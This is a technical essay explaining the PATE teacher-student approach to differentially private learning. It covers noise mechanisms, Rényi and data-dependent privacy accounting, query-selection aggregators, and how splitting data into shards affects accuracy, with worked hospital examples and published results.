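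The paper contains two mistakes that could mislead someone using it to set the noise level. It says that a large $\gamma$ gives strong privacy, but a larger $\gamma$ means less noise and therefore weaker privacy. It also gives the privacy loss per query as 0.05 when describing the experiments, although its theorem gives $2\gamma = 0.1$. The totals of 5.8 and 26 are unaffected because they use the theorem's value.

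### Gaussian noise and Rényi accounting

*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which has far fewer extreme values. This required a different way of measuring privacy. Laplace noise puts a fixed limit on the ratio of any output's probability with a patient's record to its probability without it. With Gaussian noise, this ratio grows without limit as outputs become more extreme, although those outputs are very rare.

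Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, introduced, limits an average of the ratio instead of its maximum. If $P$ and $Q$ are the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, it requires

$$D_\lambda(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\lambda}\right] \le \rho.$$

The number $\lambda > 1$, called the order, sets how much weight large ratios get. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy with $\delta = 0$.

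The accounting uses three rules:

- If one record can move a list of numbers by a distance of at most $\Delta$, releasing them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ costs $\rho = \lambda\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$.
- Costs of the same order add up, even if the student chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.
- A total cost of $\rho$ at order $\lambda$ implies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \rho + \ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda-1)$, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

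*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (draft, October 2026) states the definition of Rényi differential privacy and its rules for composition and Gaussian noise in the language of a proof-checking program.

When a teacher switches its vote, two counts change by one each, so the distance is $\Delta = \sqrt2$ and a query costs $\lambda/\sigma^2$. All $T$ queries together cost $T\lambda/\sigma^2$. The hospital can convert this to $\varepsilon$ at whichever order gives the lowest result, which is

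$$\varepsilon = \frac{T}{\sigma^2} + \frac{2\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

### How the number of teachers grows with the number of labels

For small $\varepsilon$ the last term dominates, so the noise has to be about

$$\sigma \approx \frac{2\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The vote gap has to be several times larger than $\sigma$, and it can't exceed the number of teachers. The number of teachers PATE needs therefore grows with the square root of the number of labels, in addition to the factor of $1/\varepsilon$ for a single label.

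The square root comes from the distance one patient can move the vote counts. Suppose the hospital writes the counts for all $T$ queries as one long list. A patient can change up to $2T$ numbers in it by one each, which moves the list by a distance of at most $\sqrt{2T}$. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that a series of answers with Gaussian noise has exactly the same privacy as a single Gaussian release, so the noise only has to hide this one distance.

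For 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the full formula gives a standard deviation of about 219 votes. A gap of four standard deviations is 877 votes, so the hospital needs nearly 900 teachers even if they all agree. Noise would overturn such a gap about once in 430 queries with two diagnoses, and at most about nine times as often with ten.

The table shows how this requirement grows. The shard sizes assume that the hospital has 60,000 patients with one record each.

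| Labels | Noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Agreeing teachers at $\varepsilon = 1$ | Records per teacher | Agreeing teachers at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Records per teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 28 | 2,143 | 272 | 221 |
| 100 | 69 | 277 | 217 | 2,720 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 219 | 877 | 68 | 8,602 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 693 | 2,772 | 22 | 27,204 | 2 |

More teachers are needed when they disagree. If a fifth of the teachers vote for the runner-up, the gap between the top two vote counts is only 60% of the teachers, and 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ require about 1,460 teachers with 41 records each. If a teacher needs 1,000 records to learn the task, the hospital would need nearly 1.5 million patients.

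The conversion from Rényi privacy to $\varepsilon$ is not exact. Calculating $\varepsilon$ directly for Gaussian noise lowers the standard deviation needed for 1,000 labels from 219 to about 167, so the hospital needs about 670 agreeing teachers instead of 877. Lebensold, Precup and Balle (2024), in *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise*, showed that a noisy maximum with Gaussian noise can have $\delta = 0$ if the counts are bounded, as votes are. Their bounds improve on earlier ones mainly when $\varepsilon$ and the dataset are small. With either improvement, the number of teachers needed still grows with $1/\varepsilon$.

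### How much Gaussian noise helps

For many queries, Gaussian noise needs far fewer teachers than Laplace noise. With 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ and the same Rényi accounting, Laplace noise has twice the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. It also has more extreme values, so with two diagnoses it needs a gap of more than 2,100 votes for the same error rate, compared with 877 for Gaussian noise. For a single query, Laplace noise needs a smaller gap, 14 votes compared with 28 for Gaussian noise.

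The advantage of Gaussian noise grows with the number of possible labels, because each additional label is another chance for an extreme value to produce a false winner. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues tested both types of noise on a task with 150 printed symbols and found that Gaussian noise consistently gave more privacy for the same accuracy. They overstate the difference in one place, where they put the chance of an error for a gap of four standard deviations at about $e^{-16}$, or one in nine million. Their formula gives the one in 430 mentioned above.

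In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a family of noise distributions that includes Laplace and Gaussian. Using 10,000 vote counts each from the original MNIST and SVHN experiments, they found almost no difference in accuracy between Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and the distributions in between. But the noise had a standard deviation of at most about ten votes, out of 250 teachers. Noise that small rarely changes the winner whatever its shape, so the result is weak evidence of how the distributions compare when the noise reaches hundreds of votes, as it must for 1,000 labels.

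### Students that need few labels

The hospital needs fewer teachers if it asks for fewer labels. At $\varepsilon = 1$, going from 1,000 labels to 100 lowers the number of teachers from 877 to 277, which roughly triples the size of each shard.

Semi-supervised learning makes this possible by using unlabelled inputs as well as labelled ones. Papernot and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces fake images and the student learns to recognise them. The student sorts every image into one of the ten classes or an eleventh class for fakes. A real image without a label still helps, because the student learns to place it in one of the first ten classes.

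On MNIST, the student had 9,000 images. It reached 98.0% accuracy with 100 of them labelled and 98.1% with 1,000 labelled, so the extra 900 labels barely helped. On SVHN, accuracy rose from 82.7% with 500 labels to 90.7% with 1,000. How far a hospital can reduce $T$ therefore depends on the task.

Papernot and colleagues also tried other ways to reduce the number of labels the student needed. Releasing the teachers' probabilities for every class improved the student too little to justify the privacy loss. Labeling the inputs on which the student's predictions were least certain raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points for the same number of labels, but semi-supervised learning worked best.

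A later student that used the semi-supervised method of *MixMatch* (2019) reached 95.2% accuracy on SVHN at $\varepsilon = 0.97$, whereas the best earlier PATE student had reached 91.6% at $\varepsilon = 4.96$. The later student improved by learning more from 10,000 public images, with no increase in the teachers' private data.

A student can also be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Malek, Mironov and colleagues (2021), in *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy*, trained 800 teachers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and added so much noise that the vote was right only 60.8% of the time. A student trained on 250 of these labels reached 86.9% accuracy. A gap of four standard deviations is therefore a safety margin, and a hospital with a good semi-supervised method can use fewer teachers.

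This works less well when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, Malek and colleagues needed 9,400 labels to reach 69.9% accuracy. Because each class has so few examples, they could use only 20 teachers, and the resulting $\varepsilon$ was 715. An $\varepsilon$ that large provides no meaningful privacy guarantee in theory, although their attack recovered little information about individual labels.

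### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the released labels and everything computed from them, including the student's weights, but not the teachers or the exact vote counts, which the hospital must keep secret. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) points out that the hospital can delete the teachers once the student is trained. The hospital must also account separately for any other use of the private data, such as comparing several students on private test records and publishing the best.

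Because all of a patient's records are in one shard, the guarantee covers them together.

If the hospital splits the data by image instead, this protection disappears. A woman with 18 mammograms in 18 different shards has images that can change 18 votes on every query, so the distance that the noise has to hide is 18 times as large. With the noise set for 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ per image, her own $\varepsilon$ is about 24, compared with 1 if the hospital shards by patient.

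The hospital could also put each family's records in a single shard, so that the privacy guarantee would cover the family's combined records. Shards don't have to be random. Several hospitals could each train one teacher on their own patients, and the guarantee would then cover each hospital's entire dataset. But with only one teacher per hospital, a useful $\varepsilon$ would require hundreds of hospitals, and a patient treated at several of them would affect several votes.

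### What the need for public inputs rules out

The student trains directly on the public inputs, so PATE does not protect them. The public inputs must therefore not include the private records, even without their labels. As a result, PATE can't be used for many tasks with sensitive inputs, such as sorting private messages or predicting illness from detailed patient histories, unless someone has already published similar data.

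Papernot and colleagues considered this a mild restriction because public collections of text, images and medical data exist. Wahdany and colleagues disagree, at least for sensitive tabular data, because public data from the same population is often unavailable. The original experiments don't settle the question because they used part of each dataset's own test set as the public inputs, so the public images matched the private ones unusually well.

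When the data is a table, a hospital can sometimes invent the inputs that the teachers label. Wahdany and colleagues generated random records within the known range of each column and had the teachers label them. At $\varepsilon = 10$, this worked about as well as using real inputs on several datasets. On one dataset with very unequal classes, the student scored only 63%, because few random records resembled the rare cases. Using part of the privacy budget to compute a noisy average and spread for each column raised the score to 88%, close to the 90% with real inputs. Invented records were clearly worse than real ones for predicting numbers instead of classes. The approach also relies on the table having relatively few columns with known limits. It is unlikely to work for X-rays, because random pixels almost never form anything like one.

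PATE doesn't need separate public inputs when only the labels are secret. In online advertising, for example, an advertising network already knows which users saw an advertisement, and only the advertiser knows who bought the product. Malek and colleagues showed that the private dataset, with its labels removed, can then serve as the public data. Every teacher can also train on all the inputs, with labels for only its own shard, so splitting the data reduces accuracy much less. However, PATE used 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation as Malek and colleagues' other method, which trains a single model on noisy labels.

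## How teacher agreement lowers the privacy cost

Worst-case accounting assigns every query the same privacy loss, however the teachers vote. Under this accounting, PATE needed 877 agreeing teachers for 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$. Data-dependent accounting uses the actual votes and assigns a smaller privacy loss when the teachers agree.

Suppose the hospital has 250 teachers and two labels, "healthy" and "ill", and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 votes to each count. On one X-ray, 210 teachers vote "healthy" and 40 vote "ill". Removing a patient changes at most one vote, so the worst case is 209 to 41, which lowers the probability of releasing "healthy" from 99.87% to 99.85%. An attacker who sees the label "healthy" learns almost nothing about that patient. If the vote on another X-ray is 145 to 105, one changed vote can lower the probability from 76.0% to 74.9%,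 a relative change about 90 times as large.

The clear vote reveals more when the noise makes "ill" the released answer, because the same patient changes the probability of that outcome by 12%. But that outcome occurs only about once in 750 queries, so it adds little to the average that Rényi accounting uses.

### From the vote gap to the privacy charge

Let $q$ be the probability that noise changes the winner. If $n_{i^*}$ is the winner's count and $n_i$ are the others, Papernot and colleagues showed in 2018 that

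$$q \le \frac12 \sum_{i \ne i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right).$$

The complementary error function, erfc, is 1 at zero and falls roughly like $e^{-x^2}$. For a vote of 210 to 40, its argument is $170/80 = 2.125$ and $q$ is about 0.0013. For a vote of 145 to 105, the argument is 0.5 and $q$ is about 0.24, so noise gives the wrong winner nearly a quarter of the time. Even without noise, the winner of the close vote is less trustworthy because 105 teachers disagree with it.

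The paper then bounds the Rényi cost of a query in terms of $q$. With the best values of its free parameters, and writing $\mu = \sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/q)}$, the bound at order $\lambda$ simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\ln\!\left[(1-q)\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e^{-(\mu-1)^2/\sigma^2}}\right)^{\lambda-1} + q\,e^{(2\mu+1)(\lambda-1)/\sigma^2}\right].$$

The first term covers the usual outcome, where the expected label wins and reveals little. The second covers the case where another label wins, which reveals more but has a weight of only $q$. As $q$ approaches zero, so does the bound. The hospital uses the smaller of this bound and the worst-case bound, $\lambda/\sigma^2$. If the first bound's conditions, such as $\lambda \le \mu + 1$, don't hold, the hospital uses the worst-case bound.

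The table gives the privacy loss for each of three votes at $\sigma = 40$, and the total $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ if every query had that vote.

| Vote | $q$ | Charge at $\lambda = 14$ | Total $\varepsilon$, 1,000 queries | Total $\varepsilon$, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 105 | 0.24 | 0.00875 | 5.99 | 23.2 |
| 210 to 40 | 0.0013 | 0.00063 | 1.47 | 6.2 |
| 240 to 10 | 0.000024 | 0.000018 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

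The close vote gets no discount at all. With 240 votes to 10, ten times as many labels less than double the total.

Agreement doesn't remove the factor of $1/\varepsilon$, however. Converting a Rényi privacy cost to $\varepsilon$ adds $\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda-1)$, so a small $\varepsilon$ requires a high order $\lambda$, and agreement stops lowering the cost at orders above roughly a quarter of the vote gap. The gap therefore has to be at least about $4\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, which is 46 votes at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 460 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With 250 teachers, even unanimous votes would bring essentially no reduction at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

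More noise can also raise the data-dependent bound on privacy loss. If the hospital doubles the noise to 80 votes, $q$ for the 210-to-40 vote rises to about 0.07 and the bound rises from 0.00063 to 0.0022. In *Generalized PTR*, Redberg, Zhu and Wang (2023) found on MNIST that the data-dependent bound changed little as they added noise, while the worst-case bound fell steadily.

The original PATE paper used a similar bound for Laplace noise. The bound lowered the total ε from 5.8 to 2.04 for 100 MNIST labels and from 26 to 8.19 for 1,000 SVHN labels, without changing the noise or the labels.

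In *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020), Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues proved that agreement reduces leakage for a broad class of noise distributions, including Laplace and Gaussian. They measured leakage as how much a released label improves an attacker's best guess about one record when the attacker knows all the others. This is a weaker guarantee than differential privacy. With 11 teachers, four labels and Laplace noise of scale 10, a vote of 5, 3, 2 and 1 leaks at most 0.0850, and a nearly even vote leaks at most 0.0858. Agreement makes almost no difference here because the noise is about as large as the whole vote. With 101 teachers, of whom 90 are known to agree, the limit falls to about 0.001.

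### Skipping contested queries

A few contested queries can use up most of the privacy budget. Suppose the teachers vote 240 to 10 on 900 of 1,000 queries and 145 to 105 on the other 100. The total $\varepsilon$ is 1.78 instead of 0.50, and the 100 contested queries account for about 98% of the Rényi privacy loss. Their labels are also the most likely to be wrong.

The Confident aggregator, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to leave them out.

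1. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_1$ to the winner's vote count.
2. If the result is below a threshold, it releases no label and the student discards the input.
3. Otherwise it adds fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma_2$ to every count and releases the label with the largest noisy count.

The first step needs noise too, because the decision to skip a query depends on private data. This check adds to the privacy loss on every query, so $\sigma_1$ is much larger than $\sigma_2$. For MNIST, with 250 teachers, the threshold was 200 votes, $\sigma_1$ was 150 and $\sigma_2$ was 40. One patient can change the largest count by at most one, so each check adds at most $\lambda/(2\sigma_1^2)$ to the privacy loss, about 28 times less than a label adds in the worst case.

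With so much noise, the check is a weak filter. At the MNIST settings, a unanimous vote passes 63% of the time and an even split passes 31% of the time. The check works better with more teachers. With 5,000 teachers, a threshold of 3,500 and $\sigma_1 = 1{,}500$, a unanimous vote passes 84% of the time and a label with 2,500 votes passes 25%. Raising the threshold to 5,000 reduces these rates to 50% and 5%, so the hospital excludes nearly all contested queries but loses half of the unanimous ones.

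Bassily and colleagues use the sparse vector technique for contested queries. Papernot and colleagues found that the technique did not seem to help PATE, where the teachers answer a constant fraction of the queries.

### Skipping what the student already knows

A label is also wasted if the student would have predicted it anyway. The Interactive aggregator therefore compares the votes with the student's predictions. If $M$ is the number of teachers and $p_j$ is the student's probability for label $j$, it computes

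$$\max_j\,(n_j - M p_j),$$

adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and asks for a label only if the result reaches a threshold.

Suppose 4,500 of 5,000 teachers identify a symbol as a comma. If the student gives "comma" a probability of 10%, which corresponds to 500 votes, the difference is 4,000 votes. If the student gives it 90%, the difference for "comma" is zero. With a threshold of 3,500 and $\sigma_1 = 2{,}000$, the query passes about 60% of the time in the first case, but only about 4% in the second if no other label has a large difference.

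When a query fails the check, the student trains on its own prediction if it is confident and otherwise discards the input. Consulting the student uses no privacy budget, because it has learned only from labels that are already private.

This works only once the student can make reasonable predictions, so Papernot and colleagues trained it in two rounds. The first round used the Confident aggregator on 6,000 queries, with a threshold of 3,500, $\sigma_1 = 1{,}500$ and $\sigma_2 = 100$. It labeled about 3,400 of them, for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.59. The second round used the Interactive aggregator on 10,000 more queries, with the same threshold, $\sigma_1 = 2{,}000$ and $\sigma_2 = 200$. The two rounds together had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.837. The checks used a third to a half of the privacy budget.

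### The results from 2018

For three of the four tasks, including Adult, a table of census records, Papernot and colleagues reused the votes of 250 teachers from the original experiments. The comparison therefore changes only the selection of votes, the noise added to them and the privacy accounting. The fourth task, Glyph, was new, with 65 million small images of 150 kinds of printed symbol, generated from over 500,000 fonts. At least 10% of the images had wrong labels, and some symbols were five times as common as others. Each of the 5,000 teachers had about 13,000 images.

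| Task | Aggregator | Threshold, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ | Labels | $\varepsilon$ | Student accuracy | Non-private accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | – | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident | 200, 150, 40 | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | Original | – | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident | 300, 200, 40 | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Adult | Original | – | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
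| Adult | Confident | 300, 200, 40 | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | Original | – | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident | 1,000, 500, 100 | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive, two rounds | as above | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

On SVHN, the student got three times as many labels for a much lower total $\varepsilon$. Most of that reduction depends on agreement among the teachers, because worst-case accounting would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 12.3 for the 3,098 labels alone. For the two new Glyph results, the paper gives worst-case $\varepsilon$ totals of 8.42 and 10.14.

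The Glyph students were still seven to nine percentage points less accurate than the non-private model. Papernot and colleagues attributed this to the uneven and mislabelled data, and noted that a model trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77% accuracy.

Some of the Glyph figures are uncertain. The paper's text gives the Confident result as 73.5% with $\varepsilon = 1.02$ and the number of answered queries in the two-round run as 10,422. The thresholds and noise levels also came from a search over many settings, and the reported privacy totals do not account for that search.

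### The computed epsilon is itself private

A data-dependent total is computed from the teachers' votes, so the total itself can reveal information about the patients. It also isn't a differential privacy guarantee. Suppose the hospital released the majority label without any noise. For a vote of 210 to 40, no single patient could change the winner, so the data-dependent $\varepsilon$ would be zero. For a vote of 125 to 124, one patient could decide the label, so the $\varepsilon$ would be infinite. The procedure is the same in both cases and isn't private, but a hospital with clear majorities could report an $\varepsilon$ of zero.

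In the original PATE paper, Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that the total should not be published without added noise, but they left this noise out of their reported values. They estimated the scale of the noise at less than 0.5 for MNIST and less than 1.0 for SVHN.

Setting that noise is difficult because one patient can change a teacher's vote on every query, and in the worst case the total could then change a great deal. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues used smooth sensitivity. For votes $v$, let $L_d(v)$ be the largest effect one more patient could have on the total after changes to up to $d$ patients' data. The smooth sensitivity is

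$$\max_{d \ge 0}\; e^{-\beta d} L_d(v).$$

If the votes are clear, many patients' data would have to change before changing one more patient's data could have a large effect, and the factor $e^{-\beta d}$ gives that case little weight.

For MNIST, smooth sensitivity was 0.0618, and the noise on the published total had a standard deviation of 0.385. Publishing the total with this noise raised its expected value from 2.00 to 2.52. For SVHN the total rose from 4.96 to 5.45, and for the two-round Glyph student from 0.837 to 1.00. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023) notes, for generative models in particular, that PATE's totals need this extra step before they can be compared with totals from methods that use worst-case accounting.

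Noise alone is not enough, though. Redberg and colleagues point out that the published total can be lower than the real one, and that publishing it does not improve the guarantee for the labels. They therefore withhold the labels until they pass a private test.

1. The hospital fixes a budget $\varepsilon'$ and has the teachers label the public inputs, but doesn't release the labels.
2. It privately computes an upper limit on the data-dependent total, with enough of a margin that the real total almost never exceeds it.
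3. It releases the labels if this limit is within $\varepsilon'$, and otherwise releases nothing.

If the test costs $\hat\varepsilon$, the whole procedure is $(\varepsilon' + \hat\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private whatever the votes are.

Redberg and colleagues tried this on MNIST with 400 teachers and 200 queries. The tested guarantee was better than the worst-case one over a wide range of noise levels for queries with strong agreement, but only at low noise levels for disputed queries. A hospital therefore has to guess in advance whether its teachers will agree enough for the test to be worthwhile.

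### Later changes to the vote

Systems from 2026 still use the aggregation methods of 2018. Wahdany and colleagues use the Confident aggregator to label their synthetic records. In *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026), which generates synthetic tables, the teachers vote on whether a record is real or generated. The system adds Gaussian noise to the count and stops training when the total privacy loss reaches a target. This stopping rule is safe when the total uses worst-case privacy losses, but with data-dependent losses the stopping time would itself depend on private votes.

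*Differentially Private Deep Learning with Smooth Sensitivity* (2020) uses smooth sensitivity to set how much noise the vote needs, which allows fewer teachers with more data each. A review, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), lists a method by Zhu and colleagues that uses nearest-neighbour search instead of splitting the data.

Some patients may accept weaker privacy than others. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe three ways to use this difference. The hospital can copy the records of patients with looser requirements into several shards, use the records of stricter patients in fewer teachers, or weight each teacher's vote according to its patients' requirements.

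A more fundamental change is to drop the assumption that one patient can alter a teacher completely. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates limits on how far a network's weights could move if up to $k$ training records changed. If the prediction is the same everywhere within those limits, no such change can affect it. The paper then uses these limits to bound smooth sensitivity. For example, if a certificate shows that changing fewer than 100 records cannot flip a yes-or-no answer, the smooth sensitivity at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ is about 0.017 instead of 1. A single network trained on all the data could then provide the stability that PATE gets from agreement among many teachers.

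Ghitu and Wicker (*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, 2026) extended this to numerical predictions and reported results several orders of magnitude better than PATE's on regression tasks, including one on Californian housing. PATE has to divide numbers into bins before teachers can vote on them, so these results are weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on diagnoses. Ghitu and Wicker acknowledge that their limits work for a narrower range of models than other private training methods do.

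### Biased labels and weak teachers

Skipping queries on which the teachers disagree changes the student's training data. With 5,000 teachers and a threshold of 3,500, an input is less than a third as likely to get a label when the leading label has half the votes as when the vote is unanimous. In a hospital, the student would train on many obvious cases and few borderline ones, and rare groups could lose the most labels.

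In the 2018 experiments, the selection seems to have helped overall. With the same number of labels, students trained on private labels almost always did better than students trained on non-private ones. Papernot and colleagues took this as confirmation that labels that use less of the privacy budget are more often correct. But overall accuracy mostly reflects common, easy inputs, so the students could still have done worse on inputs the teachers disagreed about.

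The reduction in privacy loss also depends on having accurate teachers. Suppose the hospital goes from 250 teachers to 500, which halves every shard. If the winner's share of the vote falls from 84% to 67%, the gap is still 170 votes, so the hospital has trained twice as many networks without widening it. If the share falls below 67%, the gap shrinks, so the labels get worse and each one uses more of the privacy budget.

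On Glyph, increasing the number of teachers from 100 to 5,000 kept improving the trade-off, because even the smallest shards had 13,000 images. Medical datasets are usually much smaller. *CANAL* (2026) trained a model to outline skin lesions at $\varepsilon = 8$, splitting a public dataset of skin images among different numbers of teachers. Accuracy rose steeply at first but levelled off beyond three teachers, because the smaller shards offset the benefit of less noise. *CANAL* averaged the teachers' internal features instead of counting their votes, so the best number for PATE could be quite different.

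## Accuracy of neural-network teachers trained on small shards

The theory gives the number of records a private method needs to reach a fixed accuracy. A hospital usually has a fixed dataset instead, and wants to know how much accuracy it loses by splitting the data. A network trained on 1/250 of the data doesn't generally make 250 times as many mistakes. The hospital also publishes a student model rather than one of these teachers.

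Each teacher makes more mistakes when the data is split because it sees fewer examples. The vote removes mistakes that only a few teachers make, and the student can then improve on the vote by learning from public inputs.

### From 250 teachers to one student

Papernot and colleagues measured accuracy at every stage of their original experiments. They trained 250 teachers for each dataset, with 240 images per teacher for MNIST and about 2,400 for SVHN.

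| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained on all the data | 99.18% | 92.80% |
| Average teacher | 83.86% | 83.18% |
| Noisy vote of 250 teachers | 93.18% | 87.79% |
| Student | 98.00% | 90.66% |

On MNIST, the average teacher was 15.3 percentage points less accurate than the network trained on all the data. The teachers' vote recovered 9.3 of those points and the student another 4.8, so the student was 1.2 points less accurate than the full-data network. On SVHN, the average teacher was 9.6 points less accurate than the full-data network. The vote recovered 4.6 points and the student another 2.9, which left a gap of 2.1. The average teacher made 20 times as many mistakes as the full-data network on MNIST and 2.3 times as many on SVHN. The student made 2.4 times as many on MNIST and 1.3 times as many on SVHN.

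The MNIST and SVHN teachers were about equally accurate, but the vote was wrong on 6.8% of MNIST images and 12.2% of SVHN images. If teachers with 84% accuracy made their mistakes independently, the noisy vote would be wrong on only about one image in a thousand. Most of the vote's errors must therefore come from images that many teachers misclassify, and adding teachers of the same quality wouldn't fix those errors. The SVHN teachers evidently shared more of their mistakes than the MNIST teachers did.

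The student's accuracy understates the accuracy lost by splitting the data, because the student also learns from public images that the teachers lack. On MNIST it trained on 9,000 of these images, only 100 of which the teachers labelled. Measuring the loss from splitting alone would require a second student trained on the same images, with labels from a network trained on all the private data. The MNIST student was also tested on only 1,000 images, so sampling error alone is nearly a percentage point either way, and the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2 points.

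A model can learn most of what it needs from public data. *Fine-grained Private Knowledge Distillation* (2022) used local privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before sending it. It reached 98.5% accuracy on MNIST and 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. It relied on methods that cluster images without labels, so the private data was presumably needed for little more than naming the clusters.

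Papernot and colleagues warned that students may recover less of the lost accuracy on medical data, because diseases, unlike digits, weren't designed to be easy to tell apart. Their one medical experiment showed no loss, but it's weak evidence. They split 34,104 records of diabetic patients among 250 random forests, about 136 records each, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The student reached 93.94% accuracy, compared with 93.81% for a forest trained on all the records. But the student had only 500 labelled examples, so the task evidently doesn't need much data, and splitting the records does little harm.

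### What a learning curve implies

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. A common approximation is a power law, in which error is proportional to $n^{-b}$ for $n$ records. With $k$ shards, each teacher has $n/k$ records, so splitting multiplies the error by

$$k^{b}.$$

For 250 shards, this factor is 5.2 if $b = 0.3$ and 1.7 if $b = 0.1$. The exponent therefore matters much more than the number of shards. Doubling the number of shards to 500 at $b = 0.1$ raises each teacher's error by only 7%.

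Published accuracies allow a rough estimate of $b$ for three tasks. For the third, *Private-kNN* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) tested PATE on Market1501, a set of photographs of people labelled with 30 attributes each.

| Task | Shards | Error with all the data | Average teacher's error | Implied $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 250 | 0.82% | 16.14% | 0.54 |
| SVHN | 250 | 7.20% | 16.82% | 0.15 |
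| Market1501 | 300 | 7.9% | 29% | 0.23 |

The error rates were measured, but each exponent is inferred from only two points, which can't show whether the curve is a power law. The exponents also depend on how much error would remain with unlimited data. If the SVHN network would still make 5% errors, perhaps because of its design, and only the rest follows a power law, the exponent is 0.30 instead of 0.15. On Market1501, Zhu and colleagues split the data by person, so each teacher had about 40 images of just two people. This lack of variety probably hurt accuracy as much as the small number of images.

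When the exponent $b$ is small, error falls slowly as data is added, so each teacher loses only a little accuracy by training on a small shard, but a hospital that wants that accuracy back has to collect an enormous amount of data. To halve its error, a model needs $2^{1/b}$ times as many records, which is about 10 times for $b = 0.3$ and 1,024 times for $b = 0.1$. The theoretical 1/ε increase in the data needed is then real, but a hospital that can accept slightly worse predictions may barely notice it.

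Power laws break down on very small shards. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PATE's worst-case accounting requires 8,602 agreeing teachers for 1,000 labels, which leaves each teacher seven MNIST images. With $b = 0.54$, the power law then predicts an impossible error rate of 109%. Guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time, so the real curve has to flatten out below that. A teacher with seven images can't have seen all ten digits. Its error starts to fall steadily only once it has enough examples to learn the basic differences between classes. The accuracy of a network trained on the full dataset doesn't indicate where that point is.

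### Harder images

CIFAR-10 has nearly as many images as MNIST, but cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than digits. When Zhu and colleagues applied PATE to CIFAR-10 in 2020, accuracy stayed below 50%, even with $\varepsilon$ far above 10. The same network reached 80.5% when trained without privacy on all 30,000 images that they treated as private. Such a loose privacy guarantee requires little noise, so noise can't have been the main problem. The small size of the shards is a more likely cause. Zhu and colleagues report 200 images per shard for 250 teachers, although 30,000 private images would give each teacher only 120. Starting every teacher from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 didn't solve the problem.

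The network in that experiment was small even for its time, and Zhu and colleagues note that the best networks then were over 10 points more accurate. A more recent paper, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, lists leading private results on CIFAR-10, but its only teacher–student entry is Private-kNN, which comes from the 2020 paper and doesn't split the data. The list therefore doesn't show how accurate better networks are when trained on small shards.

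The loss was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes each, of which about 160,000 were private. With 300 teachers, each trained on some 530 images, the student reached 85.0% at $\varepsilon = 7.72$. With 800 teachers and 200 images each, it reached 84.4% at $\varepsilon = 3.31$, a much stronger privacy guarantee. The shards were 2.7 times smaller, but accuracy fell by only about half a point, and some of that drop may be because the student had 500 labels instead of 600. The network trained on all the data reached 89.5%, but Private-kNN, which used all the private data without splitting it, reached only 85.2%. Splitting therefore probably explains little of the remaining five-point loss.

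The shard size a teacher needs depends on the task, so experiments on one task can't establish a safe size for another. Teachers trained on about 200 images each worked well on digits and faces but failed on CIFAR-10. On Glyph, where each of the 5,000 teachers had about 13,000 images, adding teachers still helped.

### Ensembles that resist poisoned data

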